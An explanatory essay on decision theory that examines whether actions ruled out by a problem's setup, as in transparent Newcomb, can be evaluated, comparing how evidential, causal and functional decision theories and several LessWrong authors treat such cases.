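# Whether a Decision Problem's Setup Can Be Violated, and What Makes a Problem Well-Specified

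## What is a decision problem, and what would violate its setup?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. A decision problem describes a choice by specifying what the agent can do, what she believes and what she stands to gain or lose. In a few decision problems, including some of the most debated, one of the listed actions could not happen if the rest of the description were true. Philosophers disagree about what it means to evaluate such an action, and logicians and game theorists have run into the same difficulty in their own fields.

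The usual example is transparent Newcomb. Two glass boxes stand in front of you. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1,000,000. A predictor who is never wrong filled the boxes earlier, and she put the million in the large box if and only if she foresaw that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose you consider taking both boxes, which seems to offer an extra $1,000 because the million is already there. Taking both would make the description of the problem false, because the large box is full, so the predictor must have foreseen that you would take only that box, and she is never wrong. It is then unclear what you are doing when you weigh taking both boxes against taking one, and what answer a theory of rational choice should give you.

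*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the problem to Gary Drescher, but the predictor in its version is right only 99% of the time. Other authors use different rules for filling the large box, some of which depend on what you would do if you saw it empty.

### The parts of a decision problem

A textbook chapter, *Decision Problems*, defines the elements of a decision problem that most of the literature assumes. The agent can choose among several *acts*. *States* are the features of the world outside her control that determine what each act leads to. An act and a state together produce an *outcome*. She has *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, about which state obtains. Her *utilities* are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome.

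Suppose you can get to an appointment by bus or on foot. The bus is early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic; walking makes you a little late either way. Give the early arrival a utility of 3, the very late one 0 and the walk 1, and let your credence in heavy traffic be one half. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, which beats the walk. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all states *s*, of the credence in the state times the utility of doing *a* in that state:

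EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

The standard advice is to choose an act for which this number is highest.

The chapter describes two relevant conditions. A genuine decision problem requires options that the agent can perform and can also forgo. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory much of its modern form, also required states to be causally and probabilistically independent of acts, so that what you do neither influences which state obtains nor is evidence about it. Traffic meets both of Savage's requirements, at least for a single passenger. In Newcomb's problem, your choice doesn't influence the state but is evidence about it.

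### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version now standard, you can see $1,000 in the small box, but the large box is opaque. (Both boxes were opaque in Nozick’s version; according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the change makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure.) The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the large box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Philosophers call these two acts one-boxing and two-boxing.

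| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Your choice comes too late to affect what is in the large box, but it is good evidence about what is there. Two rules for choosing treat that evidence differently. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks actions by expected utility conditional on the action being taken, so it weights each state by its probability given the act:

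V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks actions by what they would bring about, holding fixed what they do not cause. If the states are things the act does not cause, such as the contents of the box, this amounts to using the plain credences:

C(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal rule with P(outcome | do(a)), taking the do operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To apply it, you set the act to a, update your beliefs about what the act causally affects, and leave your other beliefs unchanged.

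Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through both rules for a predictor whose accuracy is R, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Treat dollars as utilities. Under EDT the values are:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000. Under CDT, let p be your credence that the large box is full. You do not change p when you imagine acting differently, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. This holds for every p, and hence for every R, so CDT always favours two-boxing.

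Newer theories also recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would give the best result, counting the effects everywhere that someone runs or predicts that procedure. Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility before it observes anything. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains that when the agent sees a full box, the best policy by that measure is to take that box alone.

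Nozick's predictor is "almost certainly" right, which is weaker than never wrong, so neither act can contradict his setup. A two-boxer could still find a million in the large box, though this would be very unlikely. A perfect predictor rules out the top right and bottom left cells of the table, where prediction and act disagree. Each row still has one possible cell, so both acts remain open. But if you can see the million in the box before you choose, the right-hand column is ruled out too, and the row for two-boxing has no possible cell left.

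In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing when the predictor is fallible. If the agent sees that the box is full, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that EDT recommends two-boxing only if the agent doesn't already give it a probability of zero. An agent who sees a full box and believes the predictor is perfect, as the problem describes, does give two-boxing a probability of zero.

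### A hitchhiker and a lesion

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in a desert and offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once safe in the city?

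Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is exactly transparent Newcomb, with the rescue in place of the full box and the payment in place of the thousand left behind. If the driver is infallible, an agent who is in the city and refuses to pay is in the same impossible position as one who takes both boxes. Some philosophers still feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, perhaps because refusing to pay seems like cheating a rescuer, and conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust. If the two problems do match, we must give up at least one of those intuitions, but the match does not settle which.

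In the smoking lesion problem, which has no predictor, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and that also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, and a follower of CDT smokes because abstaining would not remove it.

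### Three meanings of "violating the setup"

A *stipulation* is anything a decision problem takes as given, such as the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, or the sight of a full box. In the strictest sense, an action violates the setup when it is logically inconsistent with the stipulations taken together. Two-boxing in transparent Newcomb is inconsistent in this way, but only because several stipulations hold at once. If the predictor errs one time in a hundred, the two-boxer is one of the errors, and there is no contradiction. The contradiction also disappears if the agent is a simulation that the predictor runs to make the forecast, and so only seems to see a million dollars. Anyone who wants to put a value on two-boxing therefore has to decide which stipulation to drop. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if they drop the predictor's perfection, but $1,000 if they drop the full box.

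A problem's stipulations can also contradict one another, which is a fault in the problem's statement regardless of which act the agent prefers. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, retells the smoking lesion with chewing gum and throat abscesses. In one study, 90% of gum-chewers die of abscesses before the age of 50. In a second study, the death rate is 89% among chewers who carry a certain gene and 8% among chewers who do not. Any mix of these two groups would have a death rate between 8% and 89%, so the two studies cannot both be exactly right about one population. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which depends only on the direction of the differences.

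The agent's beliefs about herself create a separate difficulty. She may give an action zero or nearly zero probability even though no stipulation forbids it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. EDT's value for taking the $100 is then undefined, because P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a), and P(a) is zero. In their statement of EDT, the agent leaves such acts out of the comparison, so she takes the $1.

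Giving the $100 option a tiny positive probability makes the calculation possible, but it can still lead her to the wrong choice. Suppose she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck her brain, and a strike would mean a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Conditional on taking the $100, she loses $900 overall, so she again takes the $1.

An agent who is certain of every stipulation must give probability zero to any act that contradicts them, though she may also give probability zero to an act that contradicts none of them, such as taking the $100. If she sees the million and is certain that the predictor is perfect, coherence requires her to give two-boxing probability zero. If she suspects that the predictor might err, coherence doesn't require this, even if the problem stipulates that the predictor never errs. Whether an act has probability zero therefore depends on the agent's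 beliefs, even though the problem's description determines whether the act is impossible.

Neither of these problems need arise in the smoking lesion. Smoking and refraining are both consistent with the story, and an agent who has not made up her mind can give each a substantial probability. But her decision rule may not fit the story. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone in the population follows EDT, and EDT tells them to refrain, then nobody smokes and smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. The agent's beliefs about the correlation are then false; her probability distribution, they write, "lies to her". Those beliefs would be true only if the people around her chose by some other rule, and she would have to be unaware of this.

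Demski (2026) observes in *Coherent Care* that followers of CDT do not fit the smoking lesion either. A CDT agent who knows how she chooses expects that she and anyone like her will smoke, so she must either doubt the statistics or conclude that they describe other people. For years, this led Demski to set the problem aside as ill-defined. But some agents could never find themselves in transparent Newcomb as described, and Demski's intuition was that transparent Newcomb is well-defined. If both reactions are right, a problem is not ill-defined merely because an agent does not fit it.

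### Refusing the hypothetical

A reader who objects that no predictor could be perfect is making a different kind of complaint, because they are disputing something the problem stipulates. Neal, for instance, declines to discuss the case R = 1, seeing no way for it to arise in the real world and doubting that a participant could ever be certain of it. TimS (2012) asked people to stop challenging the axioms of thought experiments in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum that has hosted much of the recent discussion of these puzzles. In an overview of the wider debate, Chris_Leong and other contributors say the complaint is that fighting the hypothetical changes the subject, which is fine as long as you notice you are doing it. They also record the defence that a practice exercise need not be real to be useful, and that an extreme case can expose the limits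 of a rule that works well elsewhere.

These are reasonable replies to someone who prefers to discuss realistic predictors. But they don't answer a reader who accepts that the predictor is perfect and the box is full, and asks how taking both boxes can then be an option. Neal also raises this second kind of objection, calling transparent versions of the problem "not entirely coherent". If a participant would leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full, any forecast the predictor makes of their actual choice will be wrong. The usefulness of idealised cases doesn't make a correct forecast possible, so whoever poses the problem has to say what the predictor is predicting.

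## Is there a decision to make when only one action fits the description?

If taking the large box alone is the only act that fits transparent Newcomb with a full box, you might think that you have nothing to decide. Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, accepts that conclusion for the problem as literally stated, and then looks for a slightly different question that is worth asking. The argument has five steps:

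1. The predictor is perfect, and she filled the large box only if she foresaw that you would take it alone on seeing it full.
2. You see the million.
3. So she foresaw that you would take the large box alone, and you will.
4. An agent's options are the actions consistent with the description of the problem.
5. So you have one option, and the answer to "What should you do?" is "the only thing you can do".

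The first three steps only draw out what the story implies. The fourth is open to dispute, and it applies to much more than perfect predictors. As *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out, a complete description of an agent and her surroundings always determines what she will do, and often much less is enough. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a bus worth 1.5 and a walk worth 1. If the description also includes the fact that she always maximises expected utility, only taking the bus is consistent with it. The fourth step then implies that she has one option, even though hers is an ordinary textbook problem.

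This example could count against the fourth step. The traveller takes the bus because it is better than walking, which she could learn only by evaluating the walk. So walking must be an option in some sense, even though the description rules it out. Leong responds by separating two questions. An outside observer who asks "What decision maximises utility?" puts no restriction on what the agent is like, and so can compare the traveller who rides with the traveller who walks. Someone who asks "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" has already specified an agent who takes the bus. The observer can make the same kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, because one-boxers and two-boxers both fit the story. In transparent Newcomb, the visible million rules out the two-boxer no matter who is asking.

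### Erasing the full box

There are two ways to imagine an agent acting otherwise. A causal decision theorist changes the act and leaves the past alone. Suppose you are about to betray your partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The theorist imagines that you are the betraying kind until the moment of choice, then cooperate against character. Leong considers this imagined world inconsistent but a useful approximation to a consistent one, a "raw counterfactual", in which you were a cooperative person all along. The approximation is harmless as long as nothing else in the problem depends on what kind of person you were. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on that, so Leong uses raw counterfactuals there.

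With a full box in view, transparent Newcomb has only one raw counterfactual. Leong proposes erasing from the description whatever reveals what the agent will do. This includes the sight of the million, which reveals that she will leave the small box. The description then fits two cases. In one, the agent takes only the large box, finds it full, and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she takes both boxes, finds the large one empty, and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

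Erasure also changes the problem from one about an agent looking at a million dollars to one about an agent at the end of the game, whatever she saw. The rule for filling the box still refers to what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, a situation she can never be in. Leong avoids this problem by having the predictor work out her response to an input that represents the situation.

How much information about the agent to erase is not always obvious. Leong adds a second stage to the problem: one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers later choose between nothing and $10 million. If you erase everything about how the agent decides, two-boxing has no single value, because some two-boxers end up with $1,000 and others with $10,001,000. You could keep the fact that she maximises utility, but that helps to reveal her first choice. Leong solves this by evaluating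 policies that each cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly suggests supposing that you are the kind of agent who chooses a given act. You can consistently suppose this even if you are not that kind of agent. This is enough in the opaque problem, but in the transparent one, supposing that you are a two-boxer still conflicts with the million you see in front of you, so you must also disregard the million.

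Leong ends by using the remedy as a test. If you can't get perfectly consistent cases by erasing some information, "then you don't have a decision theory problem". Transparent Newcomb passes this test, but only after that information is erased.

### Leong's second thoughts

Ten months later, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong admitted that asking the agent to forget what she had seen had always felt shaky. The new account starts from three assumptions that cannot all hold for a two-boxer: she sees a million in the box, the million is there only if the predictor expects her to leave the small box, and the predictor is perfect. Leong says that people conventionally relax the first assumption so that they can compare the two acts, replacing "you see a full box" with "you see a full box, or the predictor is simulating you seeing one". This weakens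 the original statement without deleting it, and Leong thinks it is easier to defend as a reading of the same problem.

A commenter on that post wrote a short program in which the predictor simulates the agent facing a full box, and offered it as proof that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong did not dispute the program, and the issue was whether it represented the problem, whose text includes "you see a full box" but nothing about simulations. The commenter then agreed that Leong was trying to justify a reading that others had simply adopted. Formal notation does not remove this difficulty, because whoever writes the program has to choose a reading first.

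Two days later, in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong went further by asking which sentences of a problem hold in every case being compared and which hold only in the actual case. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" could be either. "The box contains either $0 or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" is clearer, because its first half would be pointless if it described only the actual case. Leong saw that this undercuts erasure, since nothing needs to be erased when the wording already shows which sentences hold throughout. When the wording doesn't show this, the problem is ambiguous and needs to be stated more clearly.

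### Demski's replies

Demski, who was unsure whether the smoking lesion was well-defined, had rejected the fourth step of the original argument in the comments beneath it. On Demski's view, a decision procedure considers each output in a given set. If you program a robot, you know which commands it can issue, and the list stays the same even if the code comes to predict reliably which command it will choose. The options don't have to be extracted from a description of the world, so nothing in the description can shorten the list. Leong had complained that once we admit one inconsistent action, we have no criterion for keeping out the rest. Demski answered that the given set is the criterion. If a procedure's possible outputs are "true" and "false", nobody needs to explain why it never considers the output "2". The hard part is saying what would follow from an action you know you will not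 take.

Leong replied that this may suit someone who is building an agent, but that an outside judge needs something else. A judge can fairly criticise an agent for overlooking an action, and some agents take shortcuts and never list their options. This is a good reason not to define options by what the agent considers, but it doesn't support the fourth step. A judge who faults an agent for overlooking an action is already treating that action as an option, even though a complete description of the agent would exclude it.

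Demski thinks of a decision problem as a world with a hole in it, where a theorist puts an agent. Several actions are possible from the theorist's perspective because he or she has not yet chosen the agent. Once the agent is in place, the world is fully specified, but she still has to reason about her actions.

In Demski's best example, Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for a perfect predictor, cooks you a meal chosen from those it predicts you will eat. Suppose it serves you one you dislike. By Leong's fourth step, your only option is to eat it. Demski advises refusing, because Omega never serves that meal to someone who would refuse it.

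Suppose the menu has a curry worth 10 to you and a pudding worth 1, and going hungry is worth 0. If you would eat either dish, Omega tosses a fair coin.

| What you would eat | What Omega serves | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Either dish | Curry or pudding, by coin toss | 5.5 |
| Only the curry | Curry | 10 |
| Only the pudding | Pudding | 1 |
| Neither | Not yet stated | Unknown |

People who would eat only the curry get 10, while people who would eat the pudding get 5.5 on average, even though eating the pudding seems better by 1 than going hungry once it is in front of you.

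The last row has no value until someone specifies what Omega does for a person who would eat nothing. Demski noticed this gap and suggested that Omega could serve nothing. The row is then worth 0, and it is best to refuse only the pudding. If Omega instead sent such people to a restaurant where the food was worth 20, it would be best to refuse everything. When the menu is poor, this rule can determine the best choice. Suppose pudding is the only dish. You should be willing to eat it if people who refuse go hungry, but not if they get a sandwich worth 3. Someone who considered only the diner with a pudding in front of her would miss that the best choice depends on this rule.

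Erasure leads to the same advice. If you erase the fact that Omega has served the pudding, all four policies are consistent and you can compare them. Leong and Demski disagree about what refusing does. Leong thinks it is only an analogy to say that you make your own situation inconsistent, because any situation you are actually in must be consistent. Demski, whose motto is that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent, thinks you literally make the situation inconsistent. On this view, your decision procedure would have you refuse the pudding, and this is why Omega never serves it.

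This dispute is partly about words, but one difference is practical. A theorist can erase a line from a problem statement, but the diner cannot forget the pudding in front of her, so she needs a reason for refusing it that still works while she is looking at it. Demski objected that on Leong's account erasing seemed to be a tool for theorists and never something agents have to do. Leong largely accepted this description, and answered that we should first understand what makes a decision good from the outside.

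Demski also doubted that erasure explains much, because forgetting has so many free parameters. Promising a solution once we know what to forget, Demski argued, is like promising a solution once we know the right counterfactuals. Transparent Newcomb supports this argument. Each row of the next table relaxes one of the three assumptions Leong later listed, and each gives a consistent case for both acts.

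| Assumption relaxed | Take the large box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You see a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The million is there only for predicted one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The first row favours one-boxing and the other two favour two-boxing. All three are consistent, so consistency gives no basis for choosing between them. Leong conceded that it was a slight exaggeration to say that a criterion for what to forget would solve the problem of counterfactuals "for free", but held that it is easier to explain why we should care about consistent cases than about inconsistent ones. That seems right, and being able to describe the worlds one is comparing is an advantage. But it gives a two-boxer no reason to prefer the first row. Leong's later appeal to convention gives a reason only to people who share the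 convention.

By February 2020, Leong no longer stopped at the conclusion that such a problem is trivial. *Reference Post* treats having one option and having several as two perspectives on the same situation, and allows either as long as you do not mix them. Leong's example is a student with an exam in a week who reasons that the result has been fixed since the start of time and goes to the beach. If we consider only what will actually happen, the student has one result and one way of spending the week. To compare studying with going to the beach, we have to imagine both choices and the result that goes with each. The student's mistake is to combine two possible choices with a single fixed result. On this account, there is a decision to make in transparent Newcomb once someone supplies the cases to compare, but the earlier disagreement about which cases to use remains.

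### Are impossible outcomes irrelevant?

A related principle, from Oesterheld's *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (2017), is that outcomes that cannot occur should not affect a choice. Leong's argument removes an action, whereas this principle removes only outcomes. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor rules out the $1,001,000 and the $0, leaving $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

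To see how this bears on causal decision theory, write x and y for the payoffs in the two impossible cells, with x for taking both boxes when the large one is full and y for taking the large one alone when it is empty. If p is your credence that the large box is full, the causal values are:

C(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × y

C(both boxes) = p × x + (1 − p) × 1,000

At the usual payoffs, x is 1,001,000 and y is 0, so two-boxing wins by 1,000 whatever p is. If x is cut to 0, one-boxing wins as soon as p exceeds about 0.001. A follower of CDT whose p is above that threshold would therefore switch to one-boxing because of a change to a prize that nobody could ever collect, so if Oesterheld's principle is true, CDT is false. The evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing are 1,000,000 and 1,000 for every x and y.

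*“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem*, a post on LessWrong, has the same table with "not possible" in the two cells, but its predictor has merely been right 100 times out of 100. The post treats a very unlikely outcome as impossible, which Oesterheld's principle does not justify. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the 1% chance of finding a million after taking both boxes adds $10,000 to the evidential value of two-boxing. One-boxing still has a much higher value because that outcome is unlikely, but the outcome is no longer irrelevant to the comparison.

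A causal theorist will say that the struck cells record what you would get in a given case, not what anyone will get. The $1,001,000 entry is what you would get by taking both boxes if the opaque box is in fact full. Gary Drescher makes the point by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box. You ask her which choice will leave you richer, and she will tell you to take both, whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing. If you take one box and find the million, you have still left behind $1,000 that you could have taken, and a table without the struck cells cannot show this.

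*against newcomb* (2025) quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who framed both sides as arguments about what is in your power. The two-boxer reasons by cases. If the box is full, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000; if it is empty, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way, you get the larger sum by taking both boxes. The one-boxer replies that you lack the power to make the forecast false, so you have the power to get either $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. The first argument holds the contents of the box fixed while you vary the act, and the second holds the accuracy of the forecast fixed. Each is valid given what it holds fixed. Calling an outcome impossible means siding with the second argument, so a two-boxer can reasonably complain that Oesterheld's principle assumes what it is supposed to prove. Horgan favoured one-boxing but could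 not show that it was the only rational choice.

The principle also needs a limit, since an outcome can be impossible merely because of what you will choose. A commenter on *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* paraphrases an example of Drescher's. You are rational, so you will never walk into traffic that you can see. It is therefore impossible that a car will hit you, so you may as well cross. This reasoning is absurd because the collision is impossible only as long as you treat it as a real danger. A chess program can safely discard illegal moves before it looks for a good one, because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal regardless of what the program chooses. An agent who discarded every outcome that would not occur would be left with only one, and if she reasoned carelessly, it might be a bad one.

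Horgan's arguments suggest where to draw the line. He relies on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which you have without using evidence about which act you will perform. Your knowledge that no car will hit you is not act-independent, since you infer it from the fact that you will stay on the pavement. But in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, you can apparently know that the forecast will match your act before you have any idea what you will do.

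*against newcomb* denies that anyone could know that the forecast and the act match. To know this, the post argues, you must either know both of them or know some law that links the causes of one to the causes of the other. If the law bypasses your deliberation, you have no choice to make, and if your deliberation still matters, you cannot know in advance that the two will match. The last step looks mistaken. Someone who types the same sum into two identical calculators can know that the displays will agree before knowing what either will show. Similarly, if the predictor runs an accurate copy of your deliberation, your deliberation determines what you do and the forecast still matches. This does not show that such a predictor could exist, only that the idea is not incoherent in the way the post alleges.

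Transparent boxes cause more trouble for the principle. If you can see the million, two-boxing has no possible outcome, so there is nothing to compare and we are back to Leong's argument. The problem is worse if the large box is empty. Suppose the predictor leaves it empty whenever she predicts that you would take both boxes on seeing it empty, and you now see it empty. Taking it alone would make her prediction wrong, so we rule that out and take both boxes for $1,000. But someone who would take the large box alone whatever they saw would have found a million in it. A commenter on *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* concluded that you should take the large box alone even when it is empty, and that you will then never find it empty. Another replied that the box *is* empty, so the thing that was never supposed to happen has already happened, and you should take the thousand.

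Part of this disagreement is about when an outcome has to be impossible. As far as you knew, the box could have held a million until you looked and saw that it didn't. The same shift occurs in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks you for a small sum. On heads, she gives you a large one if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the large reward is possible, and you can expect to gain by being someone who would pay. After tails, the reward is impossible, and if you leave it out of the problem, only a request for money remains. Anyone who states the principle must therefore specify whose knowledge counts and when. If it is the agent's knowledge when she acts, the agent should refuse to pay. A follower of updateless decision theory, who judges policies by what was possible before any observation, can accept the principle and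 pay.

A predictor can also be perfect in more than one sense. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Arif Ahmed defines an infallible predictor as one who is certainly *actually* correct, and argues that it is irrational to think this kind of infallibility affects what you should do. If so, nobody can rationally two-box against a predictor who is right 99% of the time but one-box against a perfect one, even though Oesterheld's principle rules out options only in the second case. Leong draws a similar distinction between two ways of introducing Omega. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would have been right whatever you had chosen. If an infallible source tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly, that may be a fact only about the choice you will actually make. A two-boxer can accept the second statement and still hold that taking both boxes would have brought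 $1,000 more. If the problem stipulates the first, she can no longer say that the prediction would have been wrong had she chosen differently.

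## How do the standard theories evaluate an action the setup rules out?

A decision theory compares actions by supposing that the agent takes each one. EDT, CDT and FDT do this in different ways, which diverge most for an action the agent is certain not to take. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor and the million visible, EDT leaves the value of two-boxing undefined, CDT values it at $1,001,000, and FDT values it at $1,000.

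### Conditioning on an act with probability zero

EDT can't evaluate an act with probability zero, because it would have to divide by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this problem can arise without a perfect predictor. In a deterministic world, an agent who had an accurate enough description of herself and her surroundings could evaluate only the action she will take.

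In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent ignores any action she gives probability zero, so she does whatever she is certain she will do. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if she is certain she will take one and both if she is certain she will take both, whatever the payoffs. Her action makes either belief true, so she never sees evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing that such an agent could do anything if her beliefs about herself were extreme enough.

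In transparent Newcomb, an agent who skips ruled-out actions drops two-boxing from the comparison and takes only the large box. Skipping seems to help here, but she has not found one-boxing better than any alternative, and she would still leave the small box behind if it held $2,000,000.

### Changing the act and keeping the prediction

CDT never divides by P(a), so its intervention works just as well for an act with probability zero. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Soares and Fallenstein describe the intervention as cutting the arrows that lead into the act. The prediction is not an effect of the act, so the intervention doesn't change it.

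Yudkowsky and Soares imagine questioning a follower of CDT who has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. They ask what he would have got by taking only the opaque box. He answers that he would have got nothing, because the box was empty. But in that case the predictor would have been wrong, which the setup rules out.

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) can consider a case that breaks the setup without believing it could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these hypotheticals as tools for calculation. In a deterministic world, supposing that someone acts otherwise also means contradicting the past or the laws of nature. So breaking a stipulation is not enough to refute CDT. A better test is whether calculations that break it lead to bad choices.

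Yudkowsky and Soares think they do, and argue from a problem called Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Suppose she thinks it 50.05% likely that she will stay. She then thinks it 50.05% likely that Death will be in Damascus, and CDT keeps that number fixed when she considers each act:

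C(stay) = 0.4995 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

C(flee) = 0.5005 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 499,500

Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a real 50% chance of surviving. Under CDT, this option is worth $499,499 ($500,000 less an average of $500 for travel and $1 for the coin), and she turns it down and dies.

A causal decision theorist can reply that one of the two cities is safe and that nothing stops her from going there. But she knows that without the coin, she will not be in the safe one. She turns down the coin, her only chance of survival, because CDT assigns her an equally good chance without it, even though she knows she doesn't have that chance. This is stronger evidence against the intervention than its inconsistency with the story.

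### Moving the intervention

CDT's answer also depends on where one intervenes in the causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein note that a detailed physical description of an agent contains neurons or transistors, but no single part that is "the act". *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post about Pearl's causal graphs, compares three nodes on which an agent could intervene: her action, her "innards" (the circuitry between what she senses and what she does), and the output of the algorithm she runs.

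Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's internal state. Changing that state changes both the prediction and the act, so an agent who intervenes there takes one box without having to imagine that the predictor made a mistake. She does have to imagine that her internal state no longer depends on what caused it. If the predictor had relied on the agent's upbringing instead of a scan, the hypothetical would again contain a false prediction.

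Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues on similar grounds that even a causal decision theorist should take one box. His model is the toxin puzzle, in which you win $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and a brain scanner checks only your intention. Once noon comes, you have no reason to drink. But if you can decide before midnight whether to drink, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of feeling awful. Spohn likewise treats the decision in Newcomb's problem as a cause of both the prediction and the act, so it must come before the prediction, even though you may hear about the boxes only afterwards. He suggests that you were committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, and he concedes that this may be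 the weak part of his account.

FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a mathematical function. In transparent Newcomb, one input to this function is what the agent sees. Suppose the function returns two-boxing when she sees a full box. A perfect predictor then leaves the box empty, so she sees an empty box and does whatever the function returns for that input. If it also returns two-boxing there, she gets $1,000. An agent following FDT therefore values two-boxing in front of a full box at $1,000, even while she is looking at the million.

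The prediction now matches the act, but a function's output for a given input is a matter of logic. If the function returns one-boxing, there is no possible world in which it returns two-boxing, just as there is no possible world in which 6,288 + 1,048 doesn't equal 7,336. FDT therefore relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals about what would be true if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of these. In their formula, they assume a graph that shows what else would change if the function's output changed, and they call constructing such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

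They considered avoiding this by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function from her own. But the predictor has predicted the function she actually uses, so to keep the prediction accurate, she must also imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the substitute. This brings back the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those mathematicians don't know which one is the contradiction, while an FDT agent who understands her own theory is almost certain that it returns one-boxing. She is more like someone asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem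 were false, a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares also make.

If the predictor in transparent Newcomb is perfect and the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, the three theories evaluate two-boxing as follows.

| Theory | What changes in the hypothetical | What gives way | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Nothing, because it can't condition on the act | Nothing | Undefined |
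| CDT | The act | The predictor's perfection | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | The procedure's output, and with it the prediction and the act | The sight of the full box, and a fact of logic | $1,000 |

### Allowing a small chance of error

The usual defence of EDT is that nobody is ever completely certain what she will do. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang 2020) makes this defence by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. However carefully the first part has inspected the second, the second could still change slightly before it acts. Every act therefore keeps some positive probability, so EDT can give each one a value. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory to introduce uncertainty for this purpose, and a worked example shows one reason to agree with them.

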